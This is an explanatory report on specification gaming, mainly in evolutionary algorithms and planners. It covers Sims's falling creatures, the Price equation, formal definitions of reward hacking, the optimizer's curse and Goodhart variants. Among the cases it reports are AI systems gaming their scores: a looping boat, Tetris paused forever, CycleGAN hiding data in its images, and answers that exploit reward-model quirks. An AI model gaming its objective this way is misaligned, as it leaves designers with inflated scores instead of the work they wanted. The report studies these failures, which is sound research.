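# Exploits found by evolutionary algorithms and planners, and what they show about specification gaming

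## The lists and the kinds of system in them

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written without doing what its designer wanted. AI safety researchers have collected dozens of examples, and a large share of these come from evolutionary algorithms, programs that copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep the ones that score best. One of the oldest dates from 1994, when Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Sims wanted them to walk or crawl, and scored each one on its speed over the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that tall, rigid creatures that fell over evolved instead.

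Each of Sims's creatures had a small neural network that took readings from its limbs and set the torque at its joints. Sims's program measured each creature's speed from outside and used this score to decide which creatures to copy. The network had no input for the score, so there is little reason to say that a creature cheated because it wanted a high score. A few other programs on the lists do calculate a score before every move.

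### A definition without motives

The usual definition of specification gaming does not require a motive. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on the website of the AI company DeepMind, defines the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This covers a student who copies a classmate's homework and a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. The student presumably has a motive, but the falling creature fits the definition equally well.

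This is a sensible choice for a catalogue, because anyone can check whether a behaviour met an objective without determining what went on inside the system. But it also means that a system's inclusion is no evidence of what went on inside it.

Later wording is less neutral. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat "reward hacking" as another name for specification gaming and describe it as an agent discovering an unintended way to obtain reward. Sims's creature did not obtain reward in that sense. The score's only effect was that the surrounding program copied the creature's genome after its trial ended.

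### Where the score is computed and what receives it

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, which may be body plans, circuits, programs or the weights of a neural network. It tests each candidate and gives the result a numerical score, using a fitness function that the researcher wrote beforehand. It then copies the better candidates more often than the worse ones, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats the process with the new population. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, a researcher evolving a gait for a legged robot might use a fitness function that measures how far the robot walks before it falls. The candidates would be controllers, which are the parts of a system that turn what it senses into actions, and the algorithm would breed from those that got farthest. Lehman and colleagues compare this to breeding horses for speed, where the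 horse need not know what the breeder wants.

The program around the candidate holds the score and uses it for selection, the step that decides which candidates to copy. Selection needs only one number for a whole trial. The candidate usually has no access to that number, although a researcher can supply something close to it. Lehman and colleagues describe one experiment in which evolved networks received a reward or a punishment after eating an object, so that they could learn within their own lifetimes which objects were food.

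Evolution can also run without a written fitness function. In many artificial-life simulations, digital organisms compete for processor time or for memory to store their code, and whatever copies itself successfully spreads. Researchers use these simulations mostly to study evolution, not to solve engineering problems.

Reinforcement learning typically works on one controller, also called a policy, and adjusts it a little at a time. The controller acts, and the environment, or code that a designer has attached to it, returns a number called the reward. A household robot might get a positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. A training algorithm then changes the controller's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In the simplest textbook method, the change in the weights θ after an action *a* in a situation *s* is

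Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the controller takes action *a* in situation *s*, G is the total reward that followed, and α is a small step size. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. G sets how far to move them, and reverses the direction if it is negative. G is part of the rule for changing the controller, not part of π, the function that picks the actions.

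Many reinforcement learning systems train a second network to predict future reward. Some, including the deep Q-networks that learned to play Atari games, choose each action by comparing such predictions, so they hold an internal estimate of the score and use it to act. A reader therefore can't tell from the words "reinforcement learning" in a list entry whether anything in the system represents the score.

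A planner computes a score while it acts. It needs some means of predicting what its actions will lead to, such as a copy of the game, a physics simulator or a model that it has learned from data. Before moving, it runs possible action sequences through that model and adds up the predicted score of each. In symbols, it looks for the sequence a₁, …, a_H that makes the sum

r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

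as large as possible, where the situations s₂ to s_H are all predictions and H is how many steps ahead the planner looks. It then carries out the best sequence it found, or only the start of it before planning again. The score passes straight to the part that chooses the action, so a planner represents its score in a quite literal way. What it maximises is still a prediction, and the prediction can be wrong. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the master list behind DeepMind's post, has an entry on exactly this trouble: planners whose plans run through the parts of the environment that the learned model gets most wrong, and which are therefore unrealistic.

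It is often impossible to tell from the behaviour alone which kind of process produced it. Dharna and colleagues point to two walking robots that behaved in nearly the same way, and on video they seem to be using the same trick. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that turned over and moved with its feet in the air. Years later, an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with a search for varied behaviour produced a humanoid that dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the floor.

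### How the lists were made

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, announced the master list in a 2018 blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. It started with about 30 examples, many of them from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, and anyone could add to it through a web form. It covered both reinforcement learning agents and evolutionary algorithms from the start. Krakovna called the category "somewhat vague" and meant it for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60.

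The entries vary widely in quality as evidence. Most cite papers, but a copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* from April 2024 also cites a YouTube video of a creature that was supposed to stick to the ceiling, a tweet about a Roomba that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back, and a comment on the forum Hacker News.

Lehman and colleagues wrote to the mailing lists of the digital-evolution community and asked for first-hand accounts, because such results are seldom published. They received 90 submissions and kept 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. A team that finds vibrating robots in its simulation fixes the bug, reruns the experiment and publishes the second result, so people hear about the first only through stories told at conferences.

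This paper sorts its anecdotes into four categories, two of which concern exploits (an exploit is a particular way of scoring high that the designer did not intend). "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the researcher measured the wrong thing, and "unintended debugging" covers cases where the winning candidates depended on a software bug or hardware fault. The other two categories cover legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected and results that resemble something in biology. Only 11 of the paper's 27 anecdote headings belong to the exploit categories, although people often cite it as a catalogue of machines gaming their objectives.

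Even the line between an exploit and a clever solution differs from list to list. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that told two signals apart by relying on quirks of one particular chip. It appears in the master list as specification gaming, but Lehman and colleagues group it with the legitimate solutions. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the surprising and very strong move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They say they have no objective way to distinguish between such solutions.

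Dharna and colleagues published a sequel in August 2026. Its six authors include Lehman, Krakovna and Jeff Clune, an organiser of the first collection. They thought the earlier paper was too narrow because it covered only evolutionary methods, so they asked for stories from every area of AI, especially ones that might look unsafe. Of the sequel's 26 anecdotes, ten come from public interviews, blog posts and papers, and the authors count the other 16 as newly documented. At least one of those 16 was already known. In 2017, other researchers reported that CycleGAN, an image-translation system that turned aerial photographs into maps, hid the details of the photograph in the map's pixels. That finding was already on the master list.

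This paper, too, covers more than exploits. It opens with four accounts of superhuman or game-theoretically striking play and closes with four about AI in science, though some of the science accounts include attempts to get round the rules. Reinforcement learning now dominates, and only two of the 26 accounts use plain evolutionary search. In several others, a language model proposes changes and an evolutionary algorithm selects among them.

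The three collections overlap, so they are not separate bodies of evidence. Fourteen entries in the 2024 copy of the master list credit Lehman and colleagues, and three more (Thompson's circuit and two bugs in the Atari game Qbert) also appear in their paper. Six of the 26 anecdotes in the sequel retell cases from the master list. All three are also collections of striking stories rather than samples, which limits what counts of their contents can prove.

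### Sorting the master list

A count can still show what kinds of system the stories are about. The master list has columns for title, description, authors and source but not for method, so this report sorts the 62 entries in the April 2024 copy by the process that found each behaviour. The table shows the results, which rely on the wording of the entries and, for one, on a fuller account elsewhere. "Gradient training" means adjusting a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score.

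| Process | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning or other gradient training | 28 | The flipped Lego block; a boat that circles to hit the same targets and never finishes the race |
| Evolutionary algorithm or simulated evolution | 26 | The falling creature; a repaired sorting program that always outputs an empty list |
| Planner or other search during play | 5 | A game-playing program that pauses Tetris for ever to avoid losing |
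| Eurisko, a discovery program by Douglas Lenat | 2 | War-game fleets full of stationary, defenceless ships |
| No optimiser | 1 | The weapons in *Elite Dangerous* |

Of the 62 entries, 34 come from methods other than reinforcement learning or gradient training, so most of the list is not a record of what trained agents do.

The entry without an optimiser concerns the video game *Elite Dangerous*. In 2016 its computer-controlled opponents appeared with extremely powerful weapons, and the gaming site Kotaku reported it under a headline about Skynet, the hostile computer of the *Terminator* films. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes the explanation that a networking fault had apparently let the game merge the statistics and abilities of different weapons. No program searched for those weapons and there was no objective to satisfy, so the case fails DeepMind's own definition and looks like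 an ordinary bug.

Several other placements are open to argument.

- **World Models.** The entry calls the system an "agent", and it played inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom. Dharna and colleagues report that its makers trained the controller with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, so it counts as evolved, even though the imitation game was a product of gradient training.
- **Self-intersection.** This is a simulated walker that slid along the ground by clipping one leg into the other. The master list titles it "Evolved creatures", and the table follows the title. DeepMind's 2020 post uses the same case and says that the robot "figured out" the trick.
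- **Suffocation, Indolent Cannibals and Playing dumb.** All three come from simulated evolution without an explicit fitness function. In the last of them a researcher did add a filter that deleted mutants which replicated too fast. The other two have no written objective at all, so it is hard to say what specification the organisms gamed.
- **Half Cheetah.** The entry names a model-based reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning one that learns a model of its environment and can plan with it. It sits with the planners here, but it could go with reinforcement learning.
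- **Go pass and the Montezuma's Revenge treasure room.** The first comes from a reimplementation of AlphaGo, which combines a trained network with a search at every move. The second comes from Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of game situations and explores onward from them. Both count as reinforcement learning in the table, and both could count as search.
- **CycleGAN.** Its makers used gradient training but no reward, which is why the row has such a clumsy name.
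- **Long legs and Roomba.** Their place among the reinforcement learning cases rests on the wording of the entries alone.

These doubts make little difference to the overall breakdown. The evolved group would still have 21 entries if all five doubtful cases were removed, and it would have 28 if they stayed and Long legs and Roomba were added. The group of planners and similar programs could have between four and seven entries.

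The mixture matters because writers tend to draw a single lesson from it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists two products of evolution, a game player that crashed its opponent's software and robots that wiggled up walls, alongside box-surfing agents trained by reinforcement learning. It then concludes that machines, like people and animals, "respond to the incentives presented to them". That describes a planner almost literally, but it is hard to say what responded in the case of Sims's creatures, because each one kept the body and network it started with and only the make-up of the population changed from one generation to the next.

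Evolutionary cases may still teach something about other kinds of AI. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) argues this in general terms, and Lehman and colleagues offer their anecdotes as evidence that it is hard to foresee what an incentive scheme will encourage. That claim is about objectives, and it holds whether or not anything represents the score. A list of behaviours is not enough to show whether the systems themselves pursue reward or whether a process only keeps what scores well.

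## How selection produces an exploit

Sims's creatures are a good example of the evolutionary loop of varying, running, scoring and copying, because it is clear what the score could affect at each step.

Sims usually kept 300 creatures at a time. Each grew from a genome, a branching diagram that specified the blocks of the body, their sizes, the joints between them and the neural circuits inside each part. To make a new creature, the program copied one parent's genome or combined two, then altered the result at random. It might lengthen a block, add a limb or rewire a neuron, and small adjustments were more common than large ones. The program didn't use scores to choose alterations, so a change that would cripple a creature was as likely to be made as one that would speed it up.

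The program then grew the body, placed it in a simulated world and ran it for about ten seconds. The creature's sensors measured joint angles, contact and, in some experiments, the direction of a light, but not its speed. The program estimated each creature's score from time to time during the trial, but only to save computing time by stopping the ones that were doing badly.

The program gave each creature a single score at the end of its trial. It kept the 60 creatures with the highest scores, a fifth of the population, and filled the other 240 places with their offspring. A survivor with twice the score of another had twice as many offspring. If Sims had swapped two creatures' scores after their trials, both would still have moved the same way when run again. The swap would have changed only whose offspring made up the next generation.

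### Why falling over beat walking

A rough calculation shows why a score for average speed over the ten seconds favoured tall creatures. Take a stiff, uniform pole of height h that stands on one end and topples over. Its centre of mass starts directly above its foot and finishes half a pole's length to one side. It has travelled h/2 in ten seconds, so

average speed = (h/2) / 10 = h/20

A pole two metres tall scores 0.1 metres per second and a pole ten metres tall scores 0.5. Each extra metre adds 0.05, until the pole is too tall to finish falling before the trial ends. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the real creatures did better by turning somersaults, which kept them moving forwards for longer.

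Extra height was also easy to evolve. The genome stored a block's size as a few numbers, and another number set how many times the block repeated in a chain, so one small random change could always make a creature slightly taller and raise its score slightly. Walking, by contrast, needs a joint that bends, a neuron that produces a rhythm, a connection between the two, and a limb that pushes backwards while it touches the ground. A creature that lacks any one of these mostly stays where it is, and most random changes to its gait add nothing to its score.

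To fix this, Sims had the program first run each creature with its muscles off and no friction until its centre of mass stopped sinking. The program then turned on the muscles and friction and began measuring speed. A pole was already lying flat by then, so its height no longer increased its measured speed. Under this rule, Sims got creatures that shuffled, hobbled, hopped and crawled like inchworms, as well as some that rocked themselves forwards by wagging an appendage in the air.

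Different bodies now scored highest because Sims had changed how the score was calculated. The loop was otherwise the same, and Sims had not trained any creature to stop falling. Sims took a similar precaution with swimming, giving extra weight to speed late in the trial so that a single push at the start would not be enough. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a web page about the project, Sims mentions a reel of outtakes that shows "unexpected methods of cheating".

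### A fix with a loophole of its own

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* describes a common experience in which a researcher patches the fitness function to stop one exploit, and the patch may lead to another exploit that needs another patch.

This happened to Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague, whose *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008) proposed a new algorithm for evolving a robot's body together with its controller. Lehman and colleagues report that Krčah also bred simulated creatures to jump. At first, each creature's score was the greatest height its centre of mass reached. This mostly worked, and produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground.

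But a tall creature can have a high centre of mass without jumping, and in some of Krčah's runs the winners were tall towers that never moved. If weight is spread evenly, a 15-centimetre creature that jumps 7 centimetres raises its centre of mass to about 14.5 centimetres, while a motionless 30-centimetre tower has its centre of mass at 15.

Krčah then rewrote the score so that standing still would earn nothing. The program identified the block closest to the ground at the start and measured how high it rose. Some of the next creatures scored almost ten times as well as before, but Krčah saw that they were not jumping. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. As the trial began, each creature kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and toppled head first, so the foot, which was the block the program measured, swung up into the air as the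 head came down.

Judged by the numbers alone, this would have looked like a great success. Sims had scored jumping by the height of whichever part of the creature was lowest at each moment. That rule would have removed much of the somersault's advantage, since the head is near the ground when the foot is at its highest. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Krčah's rule was a reasonable way to measure jumps by creatures that stay the right way up.

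### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for what one round of selection does to the average of any measurable trait. Call the trait z, which could be height, and let w be the number of copies a candidate leaves. Then

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Δz̄ is the change in average height from one generation to the next, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Cov(w, z), the covariance of copies and height, is positive if taller candidates tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if they tend to do neither. In the last term, Δz is the difference between a parent's height and the average height of its offspring. E means an average over all parents, and the w gives more weight to parents with more offspring. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the last term the transmission term.

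*Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013), by the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, derives the selection term by counting. If one type of candidate makes up a share q of the population, its share after copying is q·w/w̄, a change of q(w/w̄ − 1). Multiplying each type's change by its height z and adding up the results gives Cov(w, z)/w̄.

Four poles of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres have an average height of 2.5 metres. Sims's original score gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 metres per second. If the number of copies is proportional to the score and the population stays the same size, they leave 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 copies on average. The covariance is then 0.5, and the average height rises by 0.5 metres in one generation. If random changes also shortened each pole by 0.1 metres on average, the transmission term would be −0.1 and the average height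 would rise by 0.4 metres. Under Sims's revised trial, height would not affect the number of copies, so the covariance would be zero and the poles would stop getting taller.

The score enters the equation only through w. The equation has no term for what the designer wanted, and it has none for what a candidate wants or represents, unless a researcher chooses to measure that as the trait z.

This is why the Price equation applies to so many kinds of system. To use it, a researcher needs an earlier population, a later one, a trait value for each member, and a record of which earlier member each later one came from. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) cites Price's view that selection can act on collections of inanimate objects as well as on organisms. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the equation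 from natural selection to learning algorithms. So the equation can fit a system whether or not the system has goals.

How much of a change to attribute to selection is partly a matter of choice. Frank's *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses another way to divide the same total, which the philosopher Samir Okasha preferred. It puts all the effects of fitness into the covariance and leaves a second term that averages the changes between parents and offspring without weighting them by the number of offspring. Frank sees advantages and drawbacks in both forms. For example, if sick individuals never reproduce, a bias that affects only them appears in Okasha's second term, although it has no effect on the next generation. Most candidates in an evolutionary algorithm leave no offspring, which is a reason to prefer the standard form here.

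### Selection of objects and selection for properties

A positive covariance does not show that height caused the extra copies. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that a trait might cause high fitness, high fitness might cause the trait, or a third factor might cause both.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* from selection *for*. His example is a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of different sizes and a series of sieves with smaller and smaller holes. When a child shakes the tube, the smallest balls fall to the bottom. The smallest balls are all green, but they reach the bottom because of their size, not their colour. Sober would say that there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size.

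In Sims's first land trials there was selection *for* height, because height caused the high scores. There was also selection *of* any other trait the tall creatures happened to have. A creature that is just a rigid pole makes little use of its neural circuits, but if an early winner had idle neurons, its descendants would have inherited them. Idle neurons, like height, would then covary positively with the number of copies a creature left.

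Lehman and colleagues likewise describe this kind of exploit as a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. Sims meant to select for walking or crawling, but the program selected for anything that moved a centre of mass sideways in ten seconds, and for most random bodies the easiest way to do that was to be tall.

The distinction also bears on whether evolution produces systems that represent their score. Selection can favour such a representation only if it raises a candidate's score, and to do that it must change what the candidate does. It would change nothing in a rigid falling pole, which falls the same way whatever its circuits compute. In a task where a candidate does better if it can estimate its own progress, selection could well favour an internal estimate. A high score alone therefore does not show that a candidate has one. Researchers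 have to show that the estimate exists and that the candidate's success depends on it.

### A definition of a hackable score

Computer scientists have a formal definition of this kind of failure that also makes no mention of motives. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, one for what the designer truly wants and one for the proxy that the system is scored on. J₁(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns under one of them, and J₂(π) is what it earns under the other. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

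J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable when it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Over ten seconds, a creature that crawls two metres averages 0.2 metres per second, and a ten-metre pole that falls over averages 0.5. Sims's score therefore ranked the pole above the crawler, although Sims would have preferred the crawler.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a house-cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen but never ranks a worse result above a better one.

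Both results depend on which policies are available. Sims's score was hackable because the genome allowed tall bodies. If Sims had evolved only the controller for one low, four-legged body, selection could not have favored tall poles, and the same score might have been safe.

Such safe pairs disappear once the policies can include every possible random choice. Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of rewards is then unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. They argue that if a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A robot could toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the robot's average reward rises from the lowest value to the highest under both rewards.

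For any other policy π, a coin with λ = α matches it exactly under the proxy, and a coin with λ = β matches it exactly under the true reward. If α and β are different, a coin halfway between them does better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. For the pair to be unhackable, α and β must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards put all policies in the same order. This version of the proof covers policies that can remember the result of the coin toss, and Skalse and colleagues show that the conclusion also holds for policies that can't.

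The definition does not specify how the bad policy is found. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search that produces a series of candidates and tends to move towards a higher proxy reward, so the term covers both evolutionary algorithms and gradient training.

They acknowledge that this standard is strict. A single reversal anywhere makes a pair hackable, even if no realistic search would find it. They mention experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote faulty proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

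### Picking the best of many

Repeated breeding makes exploits more likely, but a single round of picking the best is enough to produce one. Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The average quality of candidates with a given score M is then

E(quality | M) = M · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) = M/2

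where an average candidate has a score of zero. Half of the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is quality and the other half is luck.

With 100 candidates, the best score will average about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality, but the candidate with that score will have a true quality of only about 1.8. The highest-quality candidate has a quality of about 2.5, but it usually loses to another good candidate whose score was raised by luck. With 10,000 candidates, the best score rises to about 5.4 and the winner's quality to about 2.7. The search still improves quality, but the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

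James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper of that name. It arises even if every estimate is right on average. If three projects are all worth zero and their estimates are off by a random error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average. A manager who always picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore be disappointed on average. Likewise, a planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted score will, on average, get a lower score than predicted.

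Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the same remedy ("just use Bayes!") and considers this form of the problem the easiest to beat. Shrinking the estimates makes the forecast less biased, but if they are all equally noisy and the same value was expected for each, their order doesn't change and the same candidate wins.

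The situation is worse when very large errors are more common than a normal distribution would allow. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also treat the score as the sum of a true goal and an error, and examine how score and goal correlate among the top scorers. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly. If the true goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, a higher score brings no further gain in the goal beyond a certain point. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, the correlation turns negative, so stricter selection makes the true result worse.

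They also give a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. Even if score and goal have a correlation of 0.99 across all candidates, keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counter-productive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Sims kept the top 20%, which requires a correlation of about 0.98 by the same rule, and repeated this selection in each of 50 to 100 generations.

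In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of quality but has the thickest tails among the worst candidates, so the true quality of the winners falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. A physics simulator can behave a bit like this, because it may be accurate for ordinary movements and wildly wrong for absurd ones. Apart from that example, these results all assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is often doubtful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal treatment without that assumption.

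Many exploits are rare accidents of this sort. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that earns an enormous score. The probability that at least one of N independent candidates triggers it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

For N = 300, the size of one of Sims's populations, this probability is about 0.03. For N = 10,000, it is 0.63. One of Sims's runs tested about 24,000 creatures over 100 generations, with 240 new creatures in each generation after the first. If those creatures had been independent, the probability would have been 0.91.

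They weren't independent, since offspring resemble their parents. This can make a bug harder to reach or much easier, depending on whether partial versions of the exploit already raise the score. Purely random search, which some program-repair tools use instead of evolution, can keep a lucky candidate but draws the next one afresh, whereas in an evolutionary run the lucky candidate has offspring. Suppose that under Sims's settings one survivor scored a thousand times as much as each of the other 59. It would be a parent of about 227 of the next 240 creatures. Nearly the whole population would soon exploit the bug, unless most random changes destroyed the ability to do so.

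People call the single-round version best-of-n sampling when they use it with language models. The model writes n answers, a second network called a reward model predicts how highly a person would rate each one, and the user gets only the answer with the highest predicted rating. The language model's weights stay the same, and it finishes each answer before the reward model scores it. Even so, an answer can win because a quirk of the reward model raises its score.

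*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how far this goes. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained other reward models on its judgments. They then selected answers with the imitations and checked the winners against the standard. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

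Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward models, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. As n grows, the true score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The imitation's score keeps rising, because adding more answers to choose from can't lower the highest score. A user who watched only that score would not see the decline.

### Which kinds of failure need an opponent

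The economist Charles Goodhart stated the original law in 1975, in connection with monetary policy. He argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

| Kind | What separates the score from the goal | Does it need an opposing agent? | Example |
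|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores contain luck or other irrelevant factors as well as quality | No | A basketball team that chooses players by height alone |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the usual relation no longer holds | No | Winds too strong for the instrument that measures them |
| Causal | The person who relies on the measure steps in and changes what it depends on | No | So many windmills that they alter the wind their builder measured |
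| Adversarial | An agent with different goals responds to the measure | Yes | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

Regressional and extremal failures require only selection. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, someone sets a threshold and keeps every state of a system that scores above it. They describe evolution as another form of the same pressure, in which the states selected in one generation determine which are likely in the next. The lucky winner among 100 noisy candidates is a regressional failure, and the candidate that triggers a one-in-10,000 bug is an extremal one.

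Sims's poles are an extremal case too. High average speed over the ground is good evidence of walking or running in ordinary animals, but selection for speed moved the population toward very tall rigid bodies, where it is evidence of falling. Speed in a ten-second trial also had more than one possible cause, since both muscles and gravity could produce it. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss measures like this, where only some of the causes matter to the goal. They classify such cases as regressional or extremal, depending on how the extra cause behaves, and neither kind requires an opponent.

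Causal failures depend on what the person in charge does. Manheim and Garrabrant's examples include a teacher who changes grades directly, which ruins them as a measure of learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a milder example from language models. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long. A reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and selection then favours longer answers that are no better. In best-of-n experiments, this should look much like a regressional failure, according to the paper.

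A few evolved programs have interfered with their own scoring, and these are harder to classify. The scheme separates a measure broken by the person in charge, such as a teacher who alters grades, from one broken by an agent with other goals, such as a pupil who alters them. An evolved program that happens to damage its test has no obvious place in the scheme, because it is not in charge of anything and may not have goals. In all three cases, the score no longer reflects the work.

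*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively raises a related objection. It notes that the regressional and extremal kinds have statistical definitions, while the definition of the adversarial kind refers to agents. The categories can therefore overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant accept when they explain that an adversary may work by making a regressional or extremal failure worse. A gap between score and goal can thus look the same with or without an adversary, and an observer would need other evidence to tell whether one was involved.

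An adversarial failure requires an agent with its own goals that responds to how someone else is using a measure. The cobra breeders, who knew about the bounty and wanted the money, were such agents, but Sims's creatures were not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also treats adversarial effects as unlikely in its 2022 language models, which it describes as too weak to carry out such strategies. It warns that its curves might stop holding for models that could.

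## Evolved materials, circuits and programs

Some things researchers evolve could not plausibly have goals. A lens design is a list of curvatures, thicknesses and types of glass, and a molecule design is a list of positions. Neither takes in information or chooses anything, yet searches through such lists have produced some of the best-known exploits. In the cases below, circuits and programs do respond to inputs, such as audio tones or lists of numbers to sort, but they never receive their score as an input.

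### Carbon atoms and layers of rock

The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. Lehman and colleagues report that the score came from the physicists' own well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, and lower energy meant a better score. The winning arrangement had every atom at the same point in space.

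A model of this sort can be accurate at ordinary distances and absurd at tiny ones. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance r, has this flaw:

E(r) = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

A, B and C are positive constants. The first term represents the repulsion between atoms that are close together, and the second represents their attraction. As r shrinks to zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the formula gives two atoms in the same place an infinitely low energy. This rarely causes problems when people start from a sensible arrangement, because the atoms never get that close. Punch's collaborators may have used a different formula with a different flaw, but a search that keeps whatever has the lowest energy will tend to exploit any such flaw it can reach.

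The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists then changed the model so that atoms could not overlap. The next search produced another very low-energy result by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Marc Schoenauer had a similar experience in geophysics, without any obvious bug. The task was to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. Layouts were scored by a standard criterion in the field, based on how the waves line up. The best layouts scored very well, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. An expert said nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data would accept them. The criterion measured agreement with the echoes and left out everything else geologists know about rock.

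### A lens 23 metres long

Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolved lens system that was twice as good as its best rivals but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The designers' slides, *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007), report a smaller advantage. The design was 23 metres long, and its blur spot, the smudge that a single point of light leaves in the image, was 23% smaller than that of the best human entry (0.00167 millimetres against 0.00218). A second evolutionary algorithm's design had a blur spot of 0.00393 millimetres, which would have put it in the middle of the human field.

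The task was a puzzle called the monochromatic quartet, which the organisers of a 1990 lens design conference had set as a friendly competition. The evolved design broke none of the puzzle's rules, so it is an exploit only if the aim was a lens that someone could build. Human competitors took the puzzle just as literally. *Monochromatic quartet explained* (1992), which sets out the thinking behind one solution, says that the solution may not be practical but that the problem did not require it to be. Gagné and colleagues were pleased with their result and entered it in a contest for machine-made designs that rival human ones. Their lens was better than all the 1990 entries, which people had believed included the best possible solution.

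The same team's next lens is a better warning because it was meant for real use. The client wanted an imaging lens less than 44 millimetres long, and human experts spent about 40 hours on their version. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005) report in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* that the evolved lens met the specifications and scored almost twice as well as the experts' lens. This may be the source of the "factor of two" in the anecdote. They then simulated factory production, where every thickness, curve and alignment is slightly off.

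| Effect of manufacturing errors | Experts' lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the size of the blur spot | 300% | 850% |
| Largest increase from any single error | 109% | 1,500% |
| Spot size that half of the lenses would beat | 25 µm | 34 µm |
| Spot size that 90% of the lenses would beat | 32 µm | 63 µm |

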